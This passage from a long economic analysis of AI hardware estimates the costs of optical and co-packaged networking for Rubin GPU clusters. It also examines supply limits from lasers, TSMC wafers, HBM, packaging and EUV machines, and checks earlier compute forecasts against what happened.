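The parts list in Patel and colleagues fits this formula. Their two-tier network for 18,432 GPUs has 18,432 transceivers of 800 Gb/s and 27,648 of 1,600 Gb/s, so the total transceiver bandwidth is four times 800 Gb/s per GPU.

A generic 1,600 Gb/s transceiver costs about $1,000, or $0.625 per Gb/s. Industry totals imply a similar price. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) forecasts the size of the market, and Applied Optoelectronics' *From 800G to 1.6T* cites a forecast of nearly 63 million modules of 800 Gb/s and above. Dividing $26 billion by 63 million modules gives $413 per module, or at most $0.52 per Gb/s.

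The switch price is less certain. Patel and colleagues estimate that CPO raises the cost of the switches by 81 percent. If that increase comes entirely from the $80,000 to $90,000 of optical engines, an ordinary 115 Tb/s switch costs about $105,000, or $0.90 per Gb/s. With three tiers, the network then costs 6 × $0.625 + 5 × $0.90 = $8.25 per Gb/s of chip bandwidth, or $2.75 per tier.

Rubin's scale-out bandwidth is 1,800 Gb/s in each direction. For 100,000 GPUs, the formula gives:

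| Scale-out network for 100,000 Rubin GPUs | Tiers | Cost per Gb/s | Total | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable modules | 3 | $8.25 | $1.49 billion | $14,900 |
| Copper to the first switch, modules above | 3 | $7.00 plus cables | $1.26 billion | $12,600 |
| CPO switches | 3 | $8.83 | $1.59 billion | $15,900 |
| Pluggable modules | 2 | $5.20 | $0.94 billion | $9,400 |
| CPO switches | 2 | $5.55 | $1.00 billion | $10,000 |

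Copper can't replace the optics above the first tier because those links are too long. Removing a tier saves more than changing the type of link. CPO switches make it easier to remove a tier because they have up to 512 ports, but a buyer can also split each port of a 144-port switch into four slower ones. That gives 576 ports, enough for about 166,000 chips in two tiers, though the cabling is more complicated.

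In this calculation CPO costs slightly more than pluggable modules. Patel and colleagues found that it lowers the cost of a three-tier network by 31 percent, but they compared it with Nvidia's own transceivers, which cost more than generic ones. CPO is cheaper when a 1,600 Gb/s module costs more than about $1,180. Even compared with Nvidia's transceivers, CPO reduces the cost of the whole cluster by only 3 percent with a three-tier network and up to 7 percent with a two-tier one.

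The switch price could also be too high. In 2024 the IEEE Electronics Packaging Society put optics at about 80 percent of the cost of a switch system at high data rates. At that share, with modules at $0.625 per Gb/s, the switch would cost $0.16 per Gb/s, and the network in the first row would cost $0.8 billion instead of $1.49 billion.

Failures add to the running cost. The three-tier network with pluggable modules has the equivalent of 675,000 modules of 1,600 Gb/s. If they last 550,000 hours on average, as Meta's modules do, about 29 fail every day.

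### Replacing copper in the scale-up network

The scale-up network carries 12,000 Gb/s per GPU in each direction, almost seven times as much as the scale-out network, but it uses a single tier of switches. With optics at both ends of every link, each GPU would need 24,000 Gb/s of optical capacity. The table shows what that would add to the $16.7 billion all-in cost of 100,000 Rubin GPUs, using Bernstein's figure of $15 billion per GW for the site to cost the extra power.

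| Optics instead of copper, 100,000 GPUs | Optics | Extra power | Site cost of that power | Added to the all-in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable modules | $1.5 billion | 50 MW | $0.74 billion | 13% |
| CPO with a 60% margin | $1.8 billion | 14 MW | $0.20 billion | 12% |
| CPO at component cost | $0.7 billion | 14 MW | $0.20 billion | 6% |

At these prices, optical links would reduce the number of GPUs that $10 billion buys from 60,000 to between 53,000 and 57,000. The extra spending would let the buyer spread a scale-up group over several racks, but it would not add bandwidth. A group too large for one tier of switches would need a second tier, which would double the amount of optics.

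### Lasers as a supply limit

Silicon can guide and modulate light but can't produce it efficiently, so silicon-based optical links need lasers made of another material, usually indium phosphide. In *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告*, 许 reports that the laser maker Lumentum was shipping over 30 percent less than its customers wanted in mid-2026, even with five factories. Its chief executive expected the shortage to become worse than the one in memory. He has an interest in describing demand as strong, but Nvidia evidently shares his concern, since it invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and its competitor Coherent.

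A lack of lasers had already limited transceiver shipments between 2023 and 2025, according to the research firm LightCounting, cited in Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. China has made the problem worse by restricting exports of indium phosphide since February 2025. *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) describes delayed licenses and sharply higher prices, and *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) reports that the material was still scarce in late November 2026.

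Manufacturers can expand output by using larger wafers. Much of the indium phosphide (InP) industry still works with wafers of 2 to 4 inches, while silicon factories use 12-inch ones. *InP substrates emerge as strategic asset* (Han, 2026) reports a shift to 4-inch and 6-inch wafers. A 6-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 4-inch one.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) needs fewer lasers per link, but it won't necessarily reduce total demand for lasers. In a 2025 presentation, NVIDIA said that pluggable modules use eight lasers per 1,600 Gb/s, while its CPO switches use two. A three-tier scale-out network for Rubin would need 54 lasers per GPU with pluggable modules and about 20 with CPO switches. If CPO also replaced copper in the scale-up network, it would add 30 lasers per GPU, bringing the total to about 50. These would mostly be high-power lasers, which are harder to make. A projection that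 puts optics into scale-up networks by 2030 should therefore not assume that the price per Gb/s will fall quickly.

### What more bandwidth buys

The benefit depends on how much time chips spend waiting for each other. If communication takes up a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*)

With four times the bandwidth, a task that spends 15 percent of its time on communication runs 1.13 times as fast, and one that spends 65 percent runs almost twice as fast.

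Madhavan and colleagues simulated prefill, the phase in which a model reads its input, for three models that activate 21 to 201 billion weights per token. They compared existing and planned Nvidia GPUs with optically linked versions that had the same computing speed and memory but four times the scale-up bandwidth and groups of up to 1,152 GPUs. For a model with 42 billion active weights on Nvidia's B300, the simulated optical links made prefill 2.6 times as fast for inputs of 1,000 tokens, 2.9 times for 128,000 tokens and 2.3 times for a million.

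Each figure is a best case, the largest improvement over a range of group or batch sizes, and the simulated batches contained about 8 million tokens in total. By the formula above, a speedup of 2.6 from four times the bandwidth means that communication previously took 82 percent of the time. The study also found speedups of up to 5.8 in some settings. Four times the bandwidth can produce at most a fourfold speedup, so part of that gain must come from keeping traffic off the slow scale-out network. The study cautions against treating the ratios as universal and found only modest gains where computing speed was the limit.

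The simulation doesn't include prices. At $0.74 per Gb/s, the optics for four times Rubin's scale-up bandwidth would cost about $71,000 per GPU. Site power would add $8,000, for a total increase of 47 percent in the all-in cost. The purchase would pay off only for tasks that spend more than about 43 percent of their time on communication. If the optics were priced at component cost, the all-in cost would rise by 23 percent, and the threshold would fall to about 25 percent.

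### Pooled memory and the price of DRAM

Optical links can also connect chips to memory outside their own package. Ding and Diep (2025), of Celestial AI, describe a 32 TB memory unit shared by 16 accelerators. Each of its 16 modules has 2 TB of ordinary DRAM and 72 GB of HBM, which holds copies of recently used data. In their simulation, the unit raised inference throughput up to 3.7-fold for a model with 405 billion weights and up to 7-fold for one with a trillion, compared with Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs and their usual links. For training, they calculated that it would save 60 to 90 percent of the energy used to move data during heavy exchanges between chips.

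Much of the throughput gain probably comes from having more memory. The unit gives each accelerator 2,000 GB, compared with 80 GB on an H100, so each can serve many more users at once. The optical connection to each module carries 7.2 Tb/s, or 0.9 TB/s, about a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth. The HBM can hold less than 4 percent of the 32 TB, so any other data also has to be read from the slower DRAM first. Rubin buyers already have a similar option without photonics, because a fast electrical link connects each GPU to its share of the CPU memory, which is up to 750 GB.

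Photonics changes how far memory can be from a chip and how many chips can share it. Sharing saves money if some chips would otherwise leave much of their memory unused, since the buyer then needs less in total. But every gigabyte still costs the market price. At the $15 per gigabyte that Bernstein's estimate implies for CPU memory in June 2026, the DRAM in Celestial AI's unit would cost about $480,000. That is $30,000 per accelerator, as much as an H100.

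## Testing the assumptions about chip production

The projections so far assume that a buyer with enough money can get the hardware at the projected price. This is nearly true for a single order of $10 billion, which takes less than 1 percent of the world's 3 nm wafers or HBM. But AI companies are all expanding at the same time. Four chip designers used over 90 percent of all HBM in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027. Prices therefore depend on how quickly a few suppliers can build factories and how much they charge in the meantime.

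### Five assumptions that estimates rarely state

| Assumption | Where it enters the formula | Error if it fails | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and PCs pay to develop new nodes | Wafer price and pace of new nodes | Too optimistic | AI becomes the main customer for a new node |
| The buyer is too small to move prices | Prices *p*(*t*) don't depend on the budget *B* | Too optimistic for large buyers | Suppliers ration output or ask for deposits |
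| Nodes arrive on time with normal yields | Transistors per mm² and yield | Too optimistic | Late volume production, or new factories for old nodes |
| Margins stay fixed | Price = cost ÷ (1 − margin) | Either direction | Gross margins in quarterly reports |
| No trade restriction or disaster interrupts supply | All prices and quantities at once | Too optimistic for most buyers | New export rules, or production concentrated in one place |

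### Who pays for new nodes

For a long time, AI chips used manufacturing technology that phone and PC makers had paid to develop. This is no longer true at TSMC. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and server CPUs, brought in 68 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21 percent. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share of TSMC's newest node will fall from nearly 100 percent at 3 nm to less than 50 percent at 2 nm.

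Lower demand from phone makers would have only a small direct effect on chip prices. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC spent a little over $8 billion on research and development in 2025, about 7 percent of its revenue. If phone makers bought nothing, the remaining customers could cover the phone makers' share of that spending by paying about 2 percent more.

Phones still help AI chips in another way, because phone chips have small dies, which better tolerate the defects of a new process. At 0.3 defects per cm², for example, 74 percent of 100 mm² dies would work, but only 9 percent of 800 mm² dies. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that TSMC's 2 nm process was suitable only for mobile chips in early 2026.

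The larger risk is that AI companies now supply much of the money for developing new nodes. A forecaster who assumes that these companies will stop increasing their budgets can't also assume that TSMC will keep developing nodes at the present pace.

### How large a $10 billion order is

Patel estimates that 1 GW of Rubin systems requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. The 60,000 GPUs that $10 billion buys need 150 to 235 MW, depending on whether Nvidia's or Bernstein's power figures apply, so they would use 8,000 to 13,000 3 nm wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 400,000 such wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the GPUs would take 0.5 to 0.8 percent of a year's output. Their HBM would cost about $280 million, or 0.8 percent of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025.

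An order of this size hardly affects prices by itself. But a projection is accurate only if the rest of the market also behaves as it did in the past, and other AI companies are acting on similar projections. If they all double their orders, the price rises for everyone.

A shortage can also leave a buyer with money it can't spend. Google asked TSMC for more TPU capacity in late 2025, and by Patel's account TSMC said it was sold out and could perhaps provide 5 to 10 percent more in 2026. The budget equation doesn't include this limit on supply. A projection should state a delivery date as well as a price, especially for a buyer who has not reserved capacity.

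### What limited production in 2025

Epoch AI estimated from chip sales how many wafers and how much memory and packaging Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used for their AI chips. It then compared the totals with world supply, shifting the supply figures to account for the weeks between when factories make and package the dies and when a chip is sold.

| Input | World supply for chips sold in 2025 | Used by the four designers |
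|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | 3.2–3.5 million | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | 580,000–625,000 | over 90% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

Packaging and memory therefore limited production, while logic had room to grow. The exact percentages are uncertain because the chip counts are estimated from revenue and assumed prices, but errors in those estimates are unlikely to account for the gap between 12 and 90 percent.

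The packaging shortage has eased since then. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, almost twice as much as a year earlier, and expects 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. The four designers' share of packaging fell to 80–85 percent as a result. A TSMC executive quoted on TrendForce's news site says packaging capacity is getting "very close" to demand. HBM has remained scarce. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK Hynix.

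Logic is becoming scarce as well. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes a shortage of TSMC's 3 nm wafers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites SemiAnalysis figures that AI accounts for just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. SemiAnalysis counts all AI-related wafers on 3 nm alone, the node to which Rubin and its competitors have moved. The 12 percent figure counts only accelerators and also covers 5 nm, which most AI chips still used in 2025. The difference between these figures therefore doesn't mean that AI's use of wafers grew fivefold in a year.

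At its 2027 share, AI also has little 3 nm capacity left to take over from other chips. Raising that share from 60 to 86 percent gives AI 1.43 times as many wafers without any new factory. Raising it from 86 to 100 percent would give only 1.16 times as many, and after that AI chip production at 3 nm can grow only as fast as total 3 nm output.

### Factories and lithography machines

A chip factory takes two to three years to build, by Patel's estimate, while Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. TSMC is adding four 3 nm factories. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) lists when each is due to start production: one in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, a second new factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting part of its 5 nm capacity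 to 3 nm.

TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, roughly 50 percent more than in 2025. Its suppliers are struggling to keep up. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that TSMC's forecast of its equipment purchases nearly doubled within six months. According to 郑, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

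Chip production is easier to predict for 2028 than for 2030 because TSMC has little time left to add factories for 2028 beyond those it has already announced. It can still decide in 2027 to build more for 2030.

The assumption about schedules and yields has held up so far. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025 with good yields, and the Arizona factory is ahead of schedule. But TSMC is also expanding 3 nm capacity, even though it said on its October 2026 earnings call that it normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target. Factories that open in 2028 will probably still make 3 nm chips in 2030, so the average accelerator sold that year may use an older process than the newest one on the roadmap.

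Factories at these nodes also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each pass through such a machine prints one layer of the pattern on a wafer. Patel calculates how many of them a gigawatt of Rubin systems requires:

- 3 nm wafers: 55,000 × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes
- all wafers, including 5 nm and memory: about 2 million passes
- one machine: 75 wafers an hour × 90% × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

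About three and a half machines, together costing $1.2 billion, can make chips for 1 GW every year. The $10 billion order would take less than a year of one machine's capacity.

Patel expected ASML's output to grow from about 70 EUV machines in 2026 to just over 100 in 2030, which would bring the world total to 700. If all of them were used to make AI chips, they could supply 200 GW a year. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML now plans to expand capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is looking for ways to add more than another 30 percent in 2028. If both increases apply fully to EUV, ASML would make about 118 machines in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. Even so, ASML says it can't fully meet demand in either year.

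Patel concludes that ASML's supply of lithography machines will be the main limit on AI computing by the end of the decade. Without any growth after 2028, the world would have about 790 of these machines at the end of 2030. If half of them were used for AI chips, they could supply 113 GW a year, which would cost about $5.6 trillion at Patel's $50 billion per GW. He puts AI-related investment in 2026 at around $1 trillion. Unless spending rises more than fivefold, money will probably limit the expansion before lithography machines do. Machines can still be scarce for a year or two, because most of the existing ones are used for other products.

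### The scarcest input

Analyses of this kind usually apply a simple rule. If every chip needs fixed amounts of each input, the scarcest input determines how many chips the industry can make:

chips = min (wafers ÷ wafers per chip, HBM ÷ HBM per chip, packaging ÷ packaging per chip)

In 2025, the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers could have supplied dies for about 62 million GPUs of Rubin's size, assuming 37 working dies per wafer. Assuming a price of $12 per gigabyte, the year's HBM was enough for only about 10 million. More logic wafers would therefore not have increased GPU production, but 10 percent more HBM would have allowed an increase of up to 10 percent, as long as packaging kept pace.

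The inputs are not completely fixed. Nvidia can use HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve, which yields 50 percent more stacks from the same number of DRAM dies. Phone makers can also give up wafers. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for smartphones would be enough for 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, according to The Decoder. At $167,000 per GPU, the installed systems would be worth $117 billion. Patel said at about the same time that phones and PCs had no more capacity to give up, which is hard to reconcile with his firm's calculation. High memory prices are already reducing demand for phones, so some of these wafers will probably become available.

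Economists describe such cases with a production function that allows for substitution:

output = (*a x*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*) *y*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *x* and *y* are the supplies of two inputs, relative to a normal year, and *a* is the weight of the first. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the formula becomes the rule of the scarcest input. If both inputs have equal weight and the supply of one falls by half, output falls by half with an elasticity of zero, by a third with 0.5, and by 29 percent with 1. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI chips, but it must be larger over three years than over three months, because designers need time to change a chip. The rule of the scarcest input therefore works well for next year but gives figures that are too low for 2030.

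Old factories are a poor substitute for new ones. In the interview with Patel, the host suggested going back to 7 nm factories, since Nvidia's 7 nm A100 still has about a third of the 16-bit speed of the newer B100. Patel replied that peak speed understates the difference. When serving large models at 100 tokens per second, Blackwell chips are about 20 times as fast as Hopper chips, although both are made with similar processes. Much of that advantage comes from faster links between chips, and a new 7 nm design could copy only part of it. Old factories would add some capacity if computing became valuable enough, but the same amount of computing would take much more power and equipment.

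The scarcest input also changes often. In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on the growth of training, followed by chip manufacturing. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that by early 2026 cloud companies were telling TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, that the supply of TSMC's chips was holding them back. A projection for 2030 that depends on one bottleneck is therefore fragile.

### Two ways to compute capacity

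A forecaster can start from the buyer's money or from the factories:

capacity = budget × performance per dollar

capacity = wafer area per year × speed per unit of area × buyer's share

Both methods should give the same result, so each can check the other. For 2026, the second method assumes that TSMC makes 3 nm wafers at its late-2025 rate of 1.6 million a year and that 60 percent of them go to AI. By Patel's ratio, those 960,000 wafers are enough for about 17 GW, or 7 million Rubin GPUs at 2.5 kW each. Together, these GPUs can perform 2.8 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits. The $10 billion budget buys 60,000 GPUs, or about 0.9 percent of the total.

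At $167,000 each, all 7 million GPUs would cost $1.2 trillion, close to Patel's figure of about a trillion dollars of investment. The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match, because TSMC has added 3 nm capacity since 2025 and much of the output goes into TPUs and other chips that cost less than Rubin. But a large error in the all-in price would have made the two totals differ widely.

The first method is more useful for a buyer with a fixed budget. The second shows whether the industry can make everything buyers plan to purchase, and it doesn't depend on profit margins.

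### A disagreement about long-run growth

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who wrote the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, debated these methods with a commenter. Nesov estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing by a factor of 3.55 a year, mostly because companies were spending more. Once spending stopped rising, growth would come only from better price-performance and would fall to a factor of 1.4 a year.

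The commenter started from chip production. For the next few years, he multiplied factors of 1.35 for better hardware, 1.65 for chip production and 1.5 for the share of chips that go into one training run, which gives about 3.3, close to Nesov's figure. For the long run, he expected 1.2 for hardware and 1.3 for production, with a constant share, which gives 1.56 a year.

Small differences in annual growth compound into large ones. Over ten years, growth by a factor of 1.4 a year produces a 29-fold increase, while growth by a factor of 1.56 a year produces an 85-fold increase.

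Most of the gap arises because the two methods describe different quantities. Nesov's 1.4 is the growth for a constant budget, while the commenter's 1.56 is the growth of the whole industry's output. The two are compatible if total spending grows by a factor of 1.56 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.11 a year. The two writers reached the same conclusion, since Nesov's method gives 1.1 × 1.4 ≈ 1.54 when investment grows by a factor of 1.1 a year. Only the 1.4 applies to a buyer with a constant budget of $10 billion, because that buyer's share of a growing market shrinks every year.

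A second unresolved disagreement is whether the cost per unit of wafer area can fall fast enough. If speed per unit of area grows by a factor of 1.2 a year and speed per dollar by 1.4, the all-in cost per unit of area has to fall by 14 percent a year (1.2 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.86). Nesov himself doubted that wafers would get cheaper, since they are becoming harder to make. The commenter suggested that chip designers' margins would collapse when investment slowed. Nesov answered that margins made up at most 60 percent of the all-in cost. Removing them entirely would make systems 2.5 times cheaper, equal to less than three years of growth in speed per dollar at 1.4 a year. If lower margins accounted for the whole 14 percent annual fall in cost, they would reach zero after six years.

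After that, the reduction would have to come from the rest of the system. Nesov pointed to advanced packaging, which spreads the cost of racks and buildings over more transistors. This can work for some years, as the calculation for a 2030 die showed. If it stops working, price-performance will grow only as fast as speed per unit of area, by the commenter's factor of 1.2 or less.

Another participant objected that even 1.2 was too high if spending stopped growing, because Nvidia and its suppliers would then stop increasing their research budgets. Nesov said the 1.4 was a starting point for adjustments and agreed that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stalled. The objection is stronger now that AI companies pay for most of TSMC's growth. It applies more to 2035 than to 2030, since TSMC has already planned its nodes through 2029.

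### How margins change

Several companies earn a margin on the same chip. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's gross margin was 57.5 percent, according to Evertiq, and TSMC's was 66.4 percent. Nvidia's was 74.8 percent in its latest quarter, and HBM makers earn an estimated 55 to 65 percent. If a company's margin moves from *m*<sub>0</sub> to *m*<sub>1</sub> over *n* years while its costs stay the same, its price changes each year by a factor of

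((1 − *m*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>))<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If Nvidia's margin fell from 75 to 50 percent over four years, its prices would fall by 16 percent a year. A trend fitted to those years would look like rapid technical progress, but the decline would end when the margin stopped falling.

In early 2026, memory makers and Nvidia were charging as much as buyers would pay, while TSMC and ASML were charging less than they could. Patel said that TSMC was not raising prices and that ASML had never raised the price of its machines by more than their performance improved. TSMC could charge much more, because the price of wafers has little effect on the total cost of a data center.

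This restraint seems to be weakening. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. Wei has said that prices will depend on the technology and on where TSMC makes the chips, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. ASML's margin rose by 3.5 points in one quarter. TSMC's fell by 1.3 points, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to growing shipments of 2 nm chips, which cost more to make at first.

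Competition could lower margins, but a slowdown in AI companies' spending is more likely to. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* puts demand for leading-edge wafers at roughly 110 to 120 percent of capacity and argues that Samsung and Intel only have to be usable where TSMC is short. As long as demand exceeds supply, a second supplier mostly adds volume and has little reason to undercut the first. After a slowdown, a buyer who still has $10 billion would get more hardware for it than the trend suggests.

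### Trade restrictions and disasters

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers. It plans to build 18 or 19 factories in the next few years, but 13 of them will be in Taiwan, so the supply's dependence on Taiwan will fall only slowly.

If *q* is the chance per year of an event that stops most of this production, the chance of reaching 2030 without one is (1 − *q*)⁴. That chance is 92 percent if *q* is 2 percent, and 81 percent if *q* is 5 percent. Nobody can measure *q*, and these values are only examples. Uninterrupted supply is the most likely outcome in both, so the central estimate can stay as it is. The forecaster should describe an interruption as a separate case, because reducing every figure by 8 or 19 percent would match neither outcome.

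Trade restrictions are more common, and they can help some buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks, worth $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. That was almost a fifth of the HBM market that quarter. New US export controls then stopped most of these sales, and American chip designers used the memory instead. The same controls made projections based on world prices useless for Chinese buyers. China's limits on indium phosphide, the material for lasers, have instead raised costs for American and Taiwanese companies. A projection should therefore state the buyer's country.

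### Learning curves and scarcity

Growing demand has two opposite effects on prices. More production gives manufacturers experience, which lowers costs. It also uses up the available capacity, which raises prices.

The usual formula for the first effect is a learning curve, also called Wright's law:

cost = initial cost × (cumulative output ÷ initial cumulative output)<sup>−*b*</sup>

Each time cumulative output doubles, the cost falls by the same share, 1 − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20 percent, for example, *b* is 0.32. Epoch AI's capacity estimates imply that TSMC's cumulative CoWoS output since the start of 2024 roughly doubled during 2026, so at that rate a packaged wafer would have become about 20 percent cheaper to make that year. In chip production, much of the learning takes the form of higher yields.

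Learning lowers costs more slowly when output grows more slowly. If output grows steadily by 30 percent a year, cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate, and a learning rate of 20 percent lowers costs by only 8 percent a year. DRAM makers have been producing chips for decades, so even a large new factory adds little to their cumulative output.

Past data can't show whether costs fall because of experience or simply with time, because both explanations produce the same straight line on a logarithmic chart as long as output grows at a constant rate. Their forecasts differ only when growth changes. If AI spending levels off around 2030, a learning curve predicts much slower cost reductions by 2035 than a trend over time does.

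Scarcity works faster. In the short run, the price has to rise until supply and demand match:

price increase ≈ excess demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The elasticities are the percentages by which supply rises and demand falls when the price goes up by 1 percent. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, excess demand of 15 percent raises the price by about 50 percent. When elasticities are small, a modest shortage can therefore cause a large price jump, like the one in memory. When a supplier such as TSMC keeps its price down, customers have to wait instead.

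A shortage of new chips can keep rental prices for older ones high despite technical progress. Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. He estimates that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newer chips, competition from them would push the H100's rental price down to about $1 an hour in 2026. Instead, AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour.

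The two effects also last for different lengths of time:

| Change | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Memory contract prices respond to a shortage | One quarter |
| Newly assigned wafers become finished AI chips | Several months |
| TSMC nearly doubles its packaging capacity | One year |
| A new chip factory starts production | Two to three years |
| Learning at 8 percent a year cuts costs in half | Eight years |

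If scarcity doubles prices, it thus cancels the savings from about eight years of such learning, but new factories can reverse the increase in three or four years. For a purchase in 2027 or 2028, contract prices and reserved capacity are a better guide than any long-run trend. For 2035, a forecaster should give more weight to production costs and normal margins. A purchase in 2030 falls in between, because the factories that TSMC and memory makers are building now will be running by then, but nobody yet knows how much other buyers will order.

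## Comparing earlier estimates with what happened

Three estimates from 2020 to 2023 are old enough to check. The 2021 estimate implied that $10 billion would buy about 20 times as much silicon as it did in 2024. A 2023 estimate got the number of GPUs about right, although its server price was almost double the actual price. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast used a growth rate that still looks reasonable, but it started from an outdated price. Most of the large errors were in starting prices, which the usual formula for forecast errors doesn't cover.

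### 100,000 wafers for $10 billion

In 2021 a forum writer known as Veedrac argued that computing could grow far beyond the largest AI systems of the time, and asked what $10 billion would buy. A leading-edge wafer cost about $20,000. With a fifth of the budget spent on wafers, the buyer would get

$2 billion ÷ $20,000 = 100,000 wafers

and the other $8 billion would pay for everything else. The company Cerebras makes a processor that takes up most of a wafer, 46,225 mm², so Veedrac counted each wafer as one such machine, at $100,000. Veedrac conceded that real Cerebras machines cost much more, but put this down to low sales volumes.

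The projected wafer price was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of $17,000 for the wafers in Nvidia's B200. The projection went wrong in the step from wafer to machine. A wafer yields about 37 working dies of the H100's size, and the table shows the stages from those dies to the data center.

| What one wafer of H100 dies turns into | Cost |
|---|---|
| The wafer | $17,000 |
| HBM for 37 GPUs, at $12 per GB | $36,000 |
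| 37 GPUs at Nvidia's price of $30,000 | $1.1 million |
| 37 GPUs installed, with network and building (2024) | $1.9–2.3 million |
| Veedrac's machine | $100,000 |

A cost of $100,000 per wafer is plausible for the parts, but buyers of installed H100s paid about 20 times that in 2024, when $10 billion bought 4,300 to 5,200 wafers' worth. Patel's ratio for Rubin systems gives 8,000 to 13,000 wafers for the same sum in 2026. This figure is presumably higher because it also includes other chips in the rack, and it is still far below the 100,000 wafers that $10 billion would buy at $100,000 each.

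Veedrac also made two smaller errors that don't affect the number of machines. Veedrac put the wafer at 10 percent of the machine's cost, but $20,000 out of $100,000 is 20 percent. Veedrac also equated 100,000 wafers with half a month's output from a $12 billion factory. By Bajarin's figures, $16 billion pays for a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month at 5 nm, so a $12 billion factory would need 2.7 months, about five times as long as Veedrac estimated.

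### Density, memory and optics

Veedrac supported the estimate with several technical forecasts, including that transistor density would probably keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had for half a century. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², or 66 million per mm², and Rubin has about 210 million per mm². Density therefore grew by a factor of 3.2 in six years, doubling every 3.6 years. The old trend would have given a factor of 5.3.

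Veedrac also cited an industry roadmap that implied a billion transistors per mm² by about 2028, 20 times the density of Nvidia's chips at the time. Reaching that density would have required doubling every 1.9 years, so the roadmap was inconsistent with the 2.5-year trend. With the gains TSMC has announced, an accelerator on its A16 process would have about 260 million transistors per mm², about a quarter of the roadmap figure. Even the densest logic cells planned for 2028 would have fewer than 400 million per mm².

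For memory, Veedrac's example was NRAM, which stores bits in carbon nanotubes that a voltage pushes together or pulls apart. Its developer, Nantero, expected 640 megabits per mm² in each layer. Veedrac calculated that eight layers on top of a Cerebras processor would hold 240 terabytes. The correct result is

640 megabits × 8 layers ÷ 8 bits per byte = 640 megabytes per mm²

640 megabytes × 46,225 mm² ≈ 29.6 terabytes

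Without the division by eight, the answer is 237 terabits, so the 240 is evidently in terabits, not terabytes. In the same passage, Veedrac correctly gave 10 gigabytes per mm² for a device with 128 layers, so eight layers should hold a sixteenth of that, or about 0.6 gigabytes per mm². But 240 terabytes on 46,225 mm² would be 5.2 gigabytes per mm².

NRAM itself has not arrived. IEEE Spectrum's *With $31.5 Million in New Funds, Nantero Keeps Up the Good Fight* recalls that in 2002 the company promised a product within two years. WikiChip Fuse's *Nantero’s NRAM, A Universal Memory Candidate?* reported that after a talk at the chip conference Hot Chips, nobody there seemed able to find a serious drawback to the technology. New owners bought Nantero in August 2021, and about a year later its chief executive was still trying to make it profitable, according to StatNano's *Leading a Carbon Nanotube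 Innovator Out of the Valley of Death*. Nantero's slide deck *Carbon Nanotube Memory Device (NRAM®)* (December 2023) still presents NRAM as an emerging replacement for DRAM, but the leading AI chips of 2026 use DRAM.

Veedrac considered some successor to DRAM all but inevitable, but didn't predict that it would be NRAM or say when it would arrive. Events can't refute such a forecast, and planners can't use it to set a budget for a particular year.

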